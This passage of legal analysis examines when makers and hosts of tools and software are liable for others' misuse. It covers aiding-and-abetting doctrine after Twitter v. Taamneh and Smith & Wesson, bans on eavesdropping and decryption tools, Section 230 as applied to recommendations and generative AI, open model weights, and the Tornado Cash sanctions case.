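The Supreme Court's fullest modern account of what counts as assistance came in a civil case. On New Year's Day 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov, acting for the Islamic State (ISIS), killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 statute that lets victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, had recommended its posts to users likely to be interested, and had done too little to remove them.

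Congress had told courts to interpret the statute by following *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision about a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had handled the accounts and correspondence for his sales of stolen goods. She was not at the scene and did not know about the killing. The court still held her liable for it because she had knowingly helped run the burglary business and violence was a foreseeable part of it.

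Under *Halberstam*, a defendant is liable for helping a wrongdoer only if the person helped committed a wrongful act, the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in something illegal, and the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. A court considers six factors to decide whether the assistance was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

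The family met the first two requirements but not the third. In the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Thomas wrote for all nine justices that the factors are all ways of identifying "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts weigh knowledge and assistance on a sliding scale, where less of one requires more of the other. A man who lends a friend a car for a robbery they have discussed gives modest help with full knowledge, and may well be liable. A company that gives enormous help to the whole public, knowing only in general terms that some users are terrorists, is near the opposite end of the scale.

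Several facts put the social-media companies there. ISIS had opened accounts like everyone else, and the companies had an arm's-length, largely indifferent relationship with it. Nobody alleged that Masharipov had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The complaint was mostly about a failure to act, and the family could not point to any duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for crime. Thomas compared creating the platforms to creating email and mobile phones. He also worried that the family's theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

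Openness protected the companies in *Taamneh* because it was evidence of their attitude. They treated terrorists like everyone else, so the family could not easily show that they had taken ISIS's side. Other facts can outweigh that evidence. The Court mentioned suppliers who provide routine services in an unusual way, or who sell "such dangerous wares" that supplying a terrorist group would amount to helping with a foreseeable attack, and it cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison. A developer who releases a dangerous tool to everyone can therefore rely on some of *Taamneh*, but the Court was describing social networks and did not consider how dangerous a product would have to be before supplying it counted as help.

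The Court's treatment of recommendation algorithms is less convincing. It regarded them as part of infrastructure that was "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any kind of post with any interested user. But a system that finds the people most receptive to a recruitment video does more for the recruiter than a telephone line does, even if it would do the same for a cookery channel. The family had also alleged that Google shared advertising revenue with ISIS, and the Court rejected this claim mainly because the complaint did not say how much money was involved. Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress that the decision was narrow and rested on the allegations in the complaint, as the Federalist Society notes. Better evidence about how a particular algorithm works could lead to a different result.

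The case concerned a terrorism statute, but Thomas wrote that "aids and abets" has the same meaning elsewhere. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomed this in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, because journalists would otherwise risk liability when their reporting happened to be useful to the people they cover.

### Gun manufacturers and the cartels

The justices applied the same reasoning to physical goods two years later. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and took to drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most suits against gun makers over criminals' use of their products. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that the law makes an exception when a company knowingly violated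 a statute on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

An appeals court let the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that merchants are not liable for every criminal misuse of their goods, even if they know it will occur "in some fraction of cases", as Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) reports. They become liable if they take steps to promote the crime, a point Kagan made using Hand's words from *Falcone*, 85 years earlier.

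Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Kagan replied that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, or even the dealers involved, and that the manufacturers mostly sold to distributors, who sold to dealers. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed controls on the dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, and wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" who breaks the law (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025)). Mexico also pointed to military-style rifles and to guns with Spanish names or images from Mexican history. These may appeal to cartels, but many ordinary Americans lawfully buy them too.

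In *Direct Sales*, the wholesaler shipped the morphine directly to one doctor, whose orders it could read. The gun manufacturers were further removed from the crime and knew about it mainly through statistics. A maker of downloadable software usually has statistical knowledge too, so it may be almost certain that someone will misuse the program but not know who.

One objection is that this rewards ignorance, since a manufacturer that traces its guns and learns which dealers supply the cartels is in a worse legal position than one that never looks. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly answers this objection, because the blindness must concern a fairly specific fact, and failing to investigate is usually not enough. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasizes that gun makers can still face suits under the exception, and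 a complaint that named dealers and traced sales would be much harder to dismiss. The Court did not decide in this case or in *Taamneh* whether the defendants had been negligent.

### Banning the tool itself

A legislature that finds these rules too forgiving can ban a tool outright. Under a ban, a prosecutor doesn't have to find a user who committed a crime or connect the maker to that user. But the legislature has to define the banned tools, and it is hard to write a definition that covers a burglar's tools without also covering a locksmith's.

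Since 1968, section 2512 of the U.S. federal criminal code has made it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years, and the law has exceptions for phone companies and government contractors. The Senate committee behind the statute gave as examples a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or fountain pens. It said a device would not be illegal merely because it was small or because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping.

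The test for listening devices is stricter than the one that protected Sony's video recorder. A listening device can have some lawful uses and still be illegal to sell if its design makes it mainly suited to secret interception.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act contains a similar ban on trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Section 1201 of the copyright code covers a tool if any one of three things is true:

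- Someone designed or produced it primarily to get around such a lock.
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- The seller markets it, or knowingly works with someone who markets it, for that use.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied this ban to Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers. His website had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, and linked to other sites that offered it. Corley's side argued that people needed the program to play purchased DVDs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player was available. The trial judge held that *Sony*, under which this might have been a good defense, did not protect a tool that section 1201 prohibited. The appeals court upheld an injunction against both the posting and the linking. The statute concerns breaking the encryption, so it did not matter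 that some users planned to use the decrypted film lawfully. The studios also did not have to prove that anyone had used DeCSS to pirate a particular film. Corley had not written the program, but the ban applied to him because he offered it to the public.

### British law on hacking tools and image generators

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 restricts hacking tools based mostly on the supplier's state of mind rather than the tool's design, because security testers and criminals often use the same tools. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" that someone will. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

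Read literally, the second version could cover a respectable company that expects a few of its customers to be criminals, which is the kind of knowledge the court in *Smith & Wesson* found insufficient. The Crown Prosecution Service has reduced this risk with guidance that asks prosecutors to consider whether the developer created the program solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. This probably protects well-known security tools in practice. An independent researcher who publishes a new tool has less evidence of this kind and has to rely on prosecutors' judgement.

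The most recent British ban concerns AI models adapted to generate sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images was already illegal in Britain, including when software generated them, but the law did not cover the models themselves. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Two further sections create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

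The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of its provisions take effect only on dates set by ministers. Some took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). As of late August, the official text of the Act listed all three image-generator offences as not yet in force. In October the Home Office published police guidance on related offences about "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images (Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026)).

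The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimize models to create abuse images. The Act does not exempt AI developers as such, but its requirement of purpose protects them, because a company that trains a general image model has not made it to create abuse images, even if it knows that some people will use it that way. This reading seems sound, but the Act does not say "primarily", so a court may have to decide whether the offence covers someone who adapts a model for several uses, including this one.

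Once a model falls within the definition, a person who supplied it must prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it, so carelessness can be enough for a conviction. Company officers are personally liable if they consented to the offence or connived at it. A service that merely stores what its users upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The platforms in *Taamneh* had no comparable duty to act on what they learned.

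### One program sold in two ways

Suppose an American company sells employers an app that records calls on work phones and forwards them to another device. A notice tells everyone on the call about the recording. The company learns from customer emails that a few buyers have found a way to secretly install the app on a partner's phone. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, the company probably hasn't aided those buyers, because they get the same product as everyone else. The wiretap-device statute probably doesn't apply either, because the notice makes the app a poor tool for secret recording. But if an employee helps one of those buyers hide the notice, the company has given individual help to a known wrongdoer.

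Sales then slow down, and the company launches a second website for jealous spouses. It promises that the app will show whether a partner is cheating and explains how to keep it hidden. The program has not changed, but the company is now promoting the illegal use, which is what Mexico could not show. If someone follows the advice and makes a secret recording, prosecutors can point to a crime that the company encouraged. Section 2512 also makes it an offence to advertise an otherwise lawful device for secret interception, even if nobody buys it. In a similar case, Hammad Akbar, whose company sold the phone-monitoring app StealthGenie, pleaded guilty in 2014 to selling and advertising an interception device and was fined $500,000.

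Aiding and abetting depends on what the supplier knew and intended when it gave the help, so the new website does not make the earlier sales criminal. Prosecutors could still use the website as evidence of what the company had wanted all along. And if the recordings pass through the company's own servers, the company is still helping its old customers, now with a different state of mind.

The case is harder if the company has no second website and keeps its sober advertising, but jealous spouses hear about the app from one another and become 80% of its customers. Knowing this is probably not enough to make the company an accomplice. If it then adds a button that hides the notice because those customers keep asking for one, a jury could infer from the design and the sales figures that the company had decided to serve them, much as the jury did with Direct Sales. The button might also make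 the app "primarily useful" for secret interception, and selling it would then be a crime however the company advertised it.

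## Does Section 230 protect the makers and hosts of tools?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, blocks many lawsuits against online services over what their users post. In copyright and aiding-and-abetting cases, a supplier's liability usually depends on what it knew or intended, but a company that Section 230 covers can win even if it knew about harmful material and left it up. The statute is the closest thing American law has to a general protection for neutral infrastructure, although it does not require a service to be neutral.

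### The wording and the three-part test

Under section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many people access to a server, such as a website, an app store or an internet provider. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided online.

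Courts have turned this into a test with three parts, and a defendant has to satisfy all of them:

- The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
- The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content.
- Someone else provided the content.

Because of the words "in part", a company that helped create content cannot treat it as entirely someone else's. The statute also does not limit federal criminal law, so it could not have helped Huddleston. Nor does it limit intellectual property law, which is why Napster's successors and Cox argued about copyright doctrine and the copyright safe harbor instead.

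### Zeran and the broad reading

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two defamation cases. CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 because it did not review what it carried. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy was a publisher because it removed offensive posts from its message boards, and was therefore responsible for a defamatory post it had missed. These rulings made it safer for a service not to review content, so Section 230 removed the added liability for moderating.

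The first appeals court to interpret Section 230 went further. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts after he complained. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit. Zeran had argued that AOL was at least like a bookseller, who can be liable for a libel they know about. The court answered that if every complaint created a risk of liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

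Other courts mostly followed *Zeran*. *Section 230*, Eric Holmes's overview for Congress, describes how they have used the statute to block a wide variety of lawsuits and override state laws. This protects hosts much more strongly than the copyright safe harbor, which a host can lose by ignoring a proper notice.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect part of Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. That part of the site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The court said that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. It found that the mandatory questions did this, but that a blank box for "additional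 comments" did not, even though some users wrote discriminatory things in it.

The court contrasted the questionnaire with an ordinary search engine, which supplies a neutral tool. Someone can search for a "white roommate", but the search engine has done nothing to make the search discriminatory. Later judges relied heavily on this idea. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a site had recommended a heroin discussion group to a man who then bought fentanyl-laced heroin through it and died. The Ninth Circuit protected the site because it recommended groups on every subject in the same way.

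The law professor Eric Goldman has long called "neutral tools" an oxymoron. He has a point, because publishers choose what to show and the statute protects them anyway. Looking for neutrality can also lead a court to wrongly deny immunity to a service because it is passive. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes a Rhode Island case about Tip411, which passes anonymous tips to the police. The judge reasoned that because the company did not monitor or filter the tips, it was not acting as a publisher and so had no immunity. Congress set out to fix a rule that exposed services to liability for moderating content, and this reasoning would expose them for not moderating it.

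Another judge has applied the neutral-tools idea more narrowly. App stores that take 30% of purchases inside casino-style games argued that they only provided neutral tools. The judge replied that neutrality helps to decide whose content something is, but does not turn processing a payment into publishing. PayPal, for example, processes payments but is not generally considered a publisher.

The case closest to software distribution is the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a car and installs software from the company's cloud storage. Outside developers wrote the software, and many of their programs, known as "delete tunes", switched off emissions controls. The government sued under the Clean Air Act, which bans parts if a principal effect is to defeat those controls. A trial judge dismissed the case because EZ Lynk had not written the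 delete tunes.

The appeals court reinstated the government's suit against EZ Lynk in August 2025. The government alleges that EZ Lynk gave two delete-tune developers early access to its system and worked with them before launch. It also alleges that one of them helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook support group, where company representatives "liked" posts about deleting emissions controls. If the government can prove these allegations, EZ Lynk recruited the developers and was not a "neutral intermediary". Goldman objects that every app store gives developers technical specifications and checks that their apps work. That is a fair objection to the evidence of early access, which the court mainly relied on. The support group is better evidence, because ordinary app stores do not help customers use apps unlawfully.

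### Claims about the product's design

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which printed the user's current speed on a photo. Many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because the parents were not blaming Snap for anything a user had posted. Like any manufacturer, Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and it could have met that duty by removing the filter, without reviewing users' messages.

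*Lemmon* is harder to use when another user does the harm. A 15-year-old boy signed up for the dating app Grindr, which matched him with adult men who sexually assaulted him. His lawyers also called the app defectively designed, but in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because Grindr would have had to stop certain users from communicating to meet its alleged duty. Roughly, Section 230 doesn't bar a design claim if the company could fix the problem without policing what its users say to one another. Plaintiffs now write their complaints with this test in mind, but how it applies to a feature is not always clear. Age checks, for example, control who can talk to whom, but a company can carry them out without reading any messages.

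### Recommendations

Nohemi Gonzalez died in the 2015 ISIS attacks in Paris. Her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended ISIS videos, and the Supreme Court took the case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In May 2023, on the same day it decided *Taamneh*, the Court sent the case back without answering that question, saying in a three-page opinion that the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* anyway. The justices have still not said what counts as treating a service as a publisher, or whether choosing what to show a particular user is part of publishing.

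Lower courts have since split. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" feed showed her videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choked themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that the feed's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not apply to them. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said weeks earlier that platforms engage in expression protected by the First Amendment when they compile and arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit added that Section 230 might have applied if Nylah had found the videos by searching.

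*Anderson* is hard to reconcile with the statute's history. Prodigy was also making its own choices when it edited its message boards, and Congress acted to protect it. A New York appeals court rejected the Third Circuit's approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a case about the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the majority worried about practically unlimited liability, since almost every platform sorts what it shows. But the court was divided, and the dissenters' view is also understandable, because a feed that picks a dangerous video for a child who never asked for it does more than store the video.

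A company that loses Section 230 protection may not gain a First Amendment defense by arguing that its algorithm is speech. A North Carolina judge denied TikTok both protections in August 2025. The judge held that the state was suing over addictive design rather than users' videos, and that the algorithm expressed no message because it merely followed users' preferences.

### The social-media trials

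The design theory has now reached juries. About 2,400 federal suits and 3,300 in California state courts accuse Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap and others of designing products to addict young people, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta argued afterwards that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform. The judge let the verdict stand, and both companies have appealed.

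New Mexico won $375 million from Meta the same month, when a jury agreed that it had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of children. In August came an order for another $567 million, for a teen mental-health fund. (The $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico under an October decision is for deceiving users about privacy, in a separate case.)

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the companies' pretrial Section 230 appeal in the federal cases. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the statute can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. A company may therefore have to go through an expensive trial before an appeals court considers the defense, which gave Meta a strong reason to settle. On 26 August it agreed to add child-safety measures and to pay 47 states a sum that court records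 put at up to $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The settlement ended a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

It is still unclear how far Section 230 protects product design, because settlements and jury verdicts set no precedent. The Los Angeles appeals are more likely to set one. Most of these plaintiffs also say the product harmed the person using it, whereas the victim of a misused tool is usually someone else.

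Congress could change the statute first. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped in November to pass online-safety legislation through the annual defense bill. Such legislation would not necessarily change Section 230.

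### Text that a model generates

When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the company running it clearly provides an interactive computer service, and a defamation suit clearly treats the company as the speaker. The dispute is over whether the invented record is the company's own content. The two legislators who wrote Section 230 think it is. Brown reports in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* that former Representative Chris Cox takes this view, and Senator Ron Wyden said in 2023 that the statute should not protect tools like ChatGPT. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after passing a law, but the text supports them, because a company loses protection for content it is responsible for creating even "in part." Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at oral argument in *Gonzalez*.

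The argument for protection is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request. Search engines have long shown extracts from other people's pages without losing protection, and a chatbot that summarizes those pages does something similar. The statute's definitions also mention software that can "digest" content. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, make sentences by rearranging words they have seen or heard, and are still liable for defamation.

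The reply seems right when the model invents facts. It is weaker when the model repeats a retrieved page word for word, or when the user supplies the lie. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbor is a thief and asks for a leaflet saying so. The chatbot writes the leaflet, but the accusation came from the man, so under *Roommates* the company could argue that it contributed nothing to what makes the leaflet unlawful.

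One judge has been skeptical of that argument. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), people who lost money in a Chinese penny-stock fraud alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to write and illustrate their ads. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar fraud, because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms, which he regarded as neutral tools, had spread the scammers' ads.

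A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove a claim. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June, as Goldman recounts in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). They alleged that Meta itself made false statements that led them to buy shares, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Roommates.com also eventually won, because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that housing discrimination law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

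*Bouck* is a trial-court ruling on allegations, and Crowell's *The pipe not the posts* notes that the court set no fixed rule for how much AI assistance is too much. AI companies have also been reluctant to test whether Section 230 protects them. Character Technologies, sued over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds instead.

### Weights that the maker no longer serves

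Suppose a company posts a model's weights. Someone downloads them and, a year after the release, runs the model on a laptop to write messages that trick a pensioner out of her savings. Nothing has passed through the company's servers since the download. The pensioner sues the company for releasing the model carelessly.

Section 230 is a poor fit here on every part of the test. The definition of an interactive computer service includes some software makers, but only if they provide or enable access to a server for multiple users, and a file on a laptop does not do that. The company could argue that it was running a website, or using someone else's, when it posted the weights, but it was posting its own material, because it created the parameters even though the training data came from millions of other people. The pensioner's claim rests on a duty not to release a dangerous product carelessly,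 which resembles the duty in *Lemmon* more than a publisher's duty to check what others write.

The company's best reply is that the stranger composed the fraud. That argument about causation may win the case, but it does not bring the company under Section 230's protection, because the pensioner is not suing it as the publisher of the messages. The argument is stronger if the stranger first retrained the model to write scams, since the altered weights are then partly the stranger's work. The pensioner could still argue that the original release made such retraining too easy.

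A maker of open weights therefore cannot count on Section 230, which protects the platforms where people discuss and share them. The White House seems to want a new protection. Its AI policy framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. This recommendation is not law, and there would be less need for it if Section 230 already protected developers from that liability.

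### Sites that host other people's weights

A site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, has a much better case. Suppose a user uploads an image model adapted to make fake nude pictures of a particular actress, and she sues the site for hosting it. The site provides an interactive computer service, someone else made the model, and she is suing over the site's failure to take it down, which counts as a publisher's decision under *Zeran*.

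The site would still have to show that weights are "information". Two appeals courts have treated software as information. In 2003 the Third Circuit protected AOL after a user posted a malicious program in a chat room, and in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) the Ninth Circuit protected Apple over a malicious app in its App Store. *Diep* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The Second Circuit mentioned both cases in *EZ Lynk* but did not decide the issue. Weights are arguably a less obvious case than a program, because they are a long list of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it, but numbers are information in any ordinary sense.

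A host can lose this protection by adding its own content or help. If its staff helped the uploader adapt the model, knowing what it was for, *EZ Lynk* would be a close precedent. Featuring the model on a "trending" page might count as the site's own speech in the Third Circuit, though returning it in a search probably would not. A host's labels and promises can also expose it to claims. In 2025 a California federal judge held that the travel site Viator might be responsible for part of a tour listing because it had added a "Badge of Excellence". An Illinois appeals court let parents sue Care.com over its own statements about background checks on nannies. A host could face a similar claim if it marked an uploaded model "safety tested" without testing it.

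Many hosts also let visitors try a model in the browser. The site then runs the model on its own computers and produces a new picture. If courts follow *Bouck*, Section 230 might protect the site from liability for storing the actress model but not for generating a picture of her with it.

Section 230 also doesn't limit federal criminal prosecutions. If a host knowingly helped someone distribute a model for making child abuse images, the statute would be no defense to a federal charge of aiding and abetting the resulting crimes.

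The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts narrower protection. It protects a host only if the host does not actually know about illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. A site that ignores a detailed complaint about the actress model could lose its protection in Europe, but would keep it under *Zeran*.

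## Can a government sanction software that nobody operates?

In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the sanctions law it relied on applies to property and nobody could own the mixer's core programs.

### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many independent computers maintain). Anyone can see which address paid which, and how much. Someone who learns that an address belongs to their neighbor can read the neighbor's payment history.

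The mixer breaks this trail with smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone calls them. Suppose Ana has 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, at an address that people know is hers. She sends it to a contract that pools deposits of exactly 100 ether, and she keeps a secret key. Later she uses the key to produce a cryptographic proof that she made one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the contract pays 100 ether to a new address. If Ana is the only depositor, anyone can guess that the new address is hers, but if thousands of people have deposited the same amount, it is very hard to tell. Each honest user therefore makes everyone else's money harder to trace, including money deposited by thieves.

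A group of developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, launched the project in 2019. At first they could change the pool contracts, but they gave up that power in 2020. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) describes a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, were immutable, so that neither the developers nor anyone else could alter, remove or stop them.

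People kept some influence over the parts around the pools, including a website and third parties called relayers, who helped with withdrawals. Ethereum charges a fee for each transaction, and a user who paid it from a known address would reveal their identity. A relayer pays the fee and takes a cut of the withdrawal, without having custody of the user's money. Users could also deal with the pools directly, without a relayer. Relayers signed up through a separate contract that could still be changed, and part of their earnings went to some holders of the project's token, TORN. Token holders could also vote in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which managed optional features but had no power over the pools.

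### What sanctions require

The main American sanctions statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". In practice the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom to sanction and publishes their names. Americans must then freeze any property of a listed person that they hold, and they need a licence to pay or supply that person or to receive anything from them.

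So the Treasury must identify a foreign person or organization that has an interest in some property. It does not need to show that the listed person intended to help a criminal. As with export violations, the government must prove intent to convict someone of dealing with a listed person, but not to impose a civil penalty.

Liability without intent works badly on a blockchain, where the recipient of a transfer can't refuse it. Fortune's *US Treasury sanctions crypto mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) raised the possibility that someone who received a few unsolicited dollars from the mixer would be in "technical violation". Willett later made much the same point.

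### Blender.io and Tornado Cash

The U.S. Treasury sanctioned its first mixer, Blender.io, in May 2022. North Korea's Lazarus Group hackers had stolen almost $620 million from a project linked to the online game Axie Infinity and passed over $20.5 million of it through Blender. The mixer had moved more than $500 million in bitcoin since 2017, according to the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Issues First-Ever Sanctions on a Virtual Currency Mixer*. Blender had operators who ran a website and Telegram channels, according to The Record's *US Treasury sanctions cryptocurrency mixer for first time, citing Ronin Network hack* (2022). The operators could turn away thieves or close the business, so sanctions gave them a reason to change their behavior.

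Three months after sanctioning Blender, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and described it in nearly the same words. It had said that Blender "indiscriminately facilitates illicit transactions", and for Tornado Cash it changed "illicit" to "anonymous". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) describes this as the first time OFAC had sanctioned "a non-entity software protocol".

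The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion. It named three sources:

- over $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen
- more than $96 million from the Harmony Bridge theft of June 2022
- at least $7.8 million from the Nomad theft that August.

Those add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the total. The $7 billion seems to be everything that had passed through the mixer, including legitimate deposits. For comparison, Willett wrote in his opinion that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering.

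The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". This makes sense as a criticism of whoever ran the website or the relayer system, but by 2022 nobody could have added controls to the pools.

In November 2022 the Treasury replaced the listing with a new one that also relied on its North Korea powers. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Treasury now described Tornado Cash as an organization made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO. That gave the Treasury a "person" to sanction. The Treasury never argued that North Korea owned or controlled the software. Americans could still read and copy the code, but they could not use the pools, and anyone with money inside had to apply for a licence to withdraw it.

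### The Van Loon ruling

Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had donated to Ukraine's war effort through the mixer for fear that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another, Kevin Vitale, started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address.

In August 2023, Judge Robert Pitman in Texas ruled for the Treasury. He accepted that Tornado Cash was an organization, that its smart contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because they brought in fees. Nobody could change the code, but he wrote that this "does not affect its status as a type of contract" (quoted in RUSI's *No Place to Hide*).

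The Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman on 26 November 2024. He had given weight to OFAC's own definition of property, but the Supreme Court had since told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. Willett, writing for all three judges, therefore began with the ordinary meaning of the word. He concluded from dictionaries, older cases and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that property must be "capable of being owned", and that an owner normally has some control over a thing and can keep others away from it. Nobody could control the pools or keep others away from them, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

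Something without an owner can still be property in this sense. Whoever tows away an abandoned car, for example, can lock it, sell it or scrap it. Nobody can take possession of an immutable contract in that way.

The Treasury then relied on OFAC's definition of property, a long list that includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a person can own rights in everything on the list, from bank deposits to patents. The Treasury argued that the pools resembled patents because Tornado Cash profited from them. But the fees came through the relayer registry, not the pools, and the Treasury had no evidence that any foreigner had collected them.

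Willett then rejected the argument that the pools were contracts. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user who deposits ether in an immutable pool deals only with code. Pitman had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, change the price or unplug it. If the developers had ever made such an offer, they withdrew it in 2020 when they gave up control.

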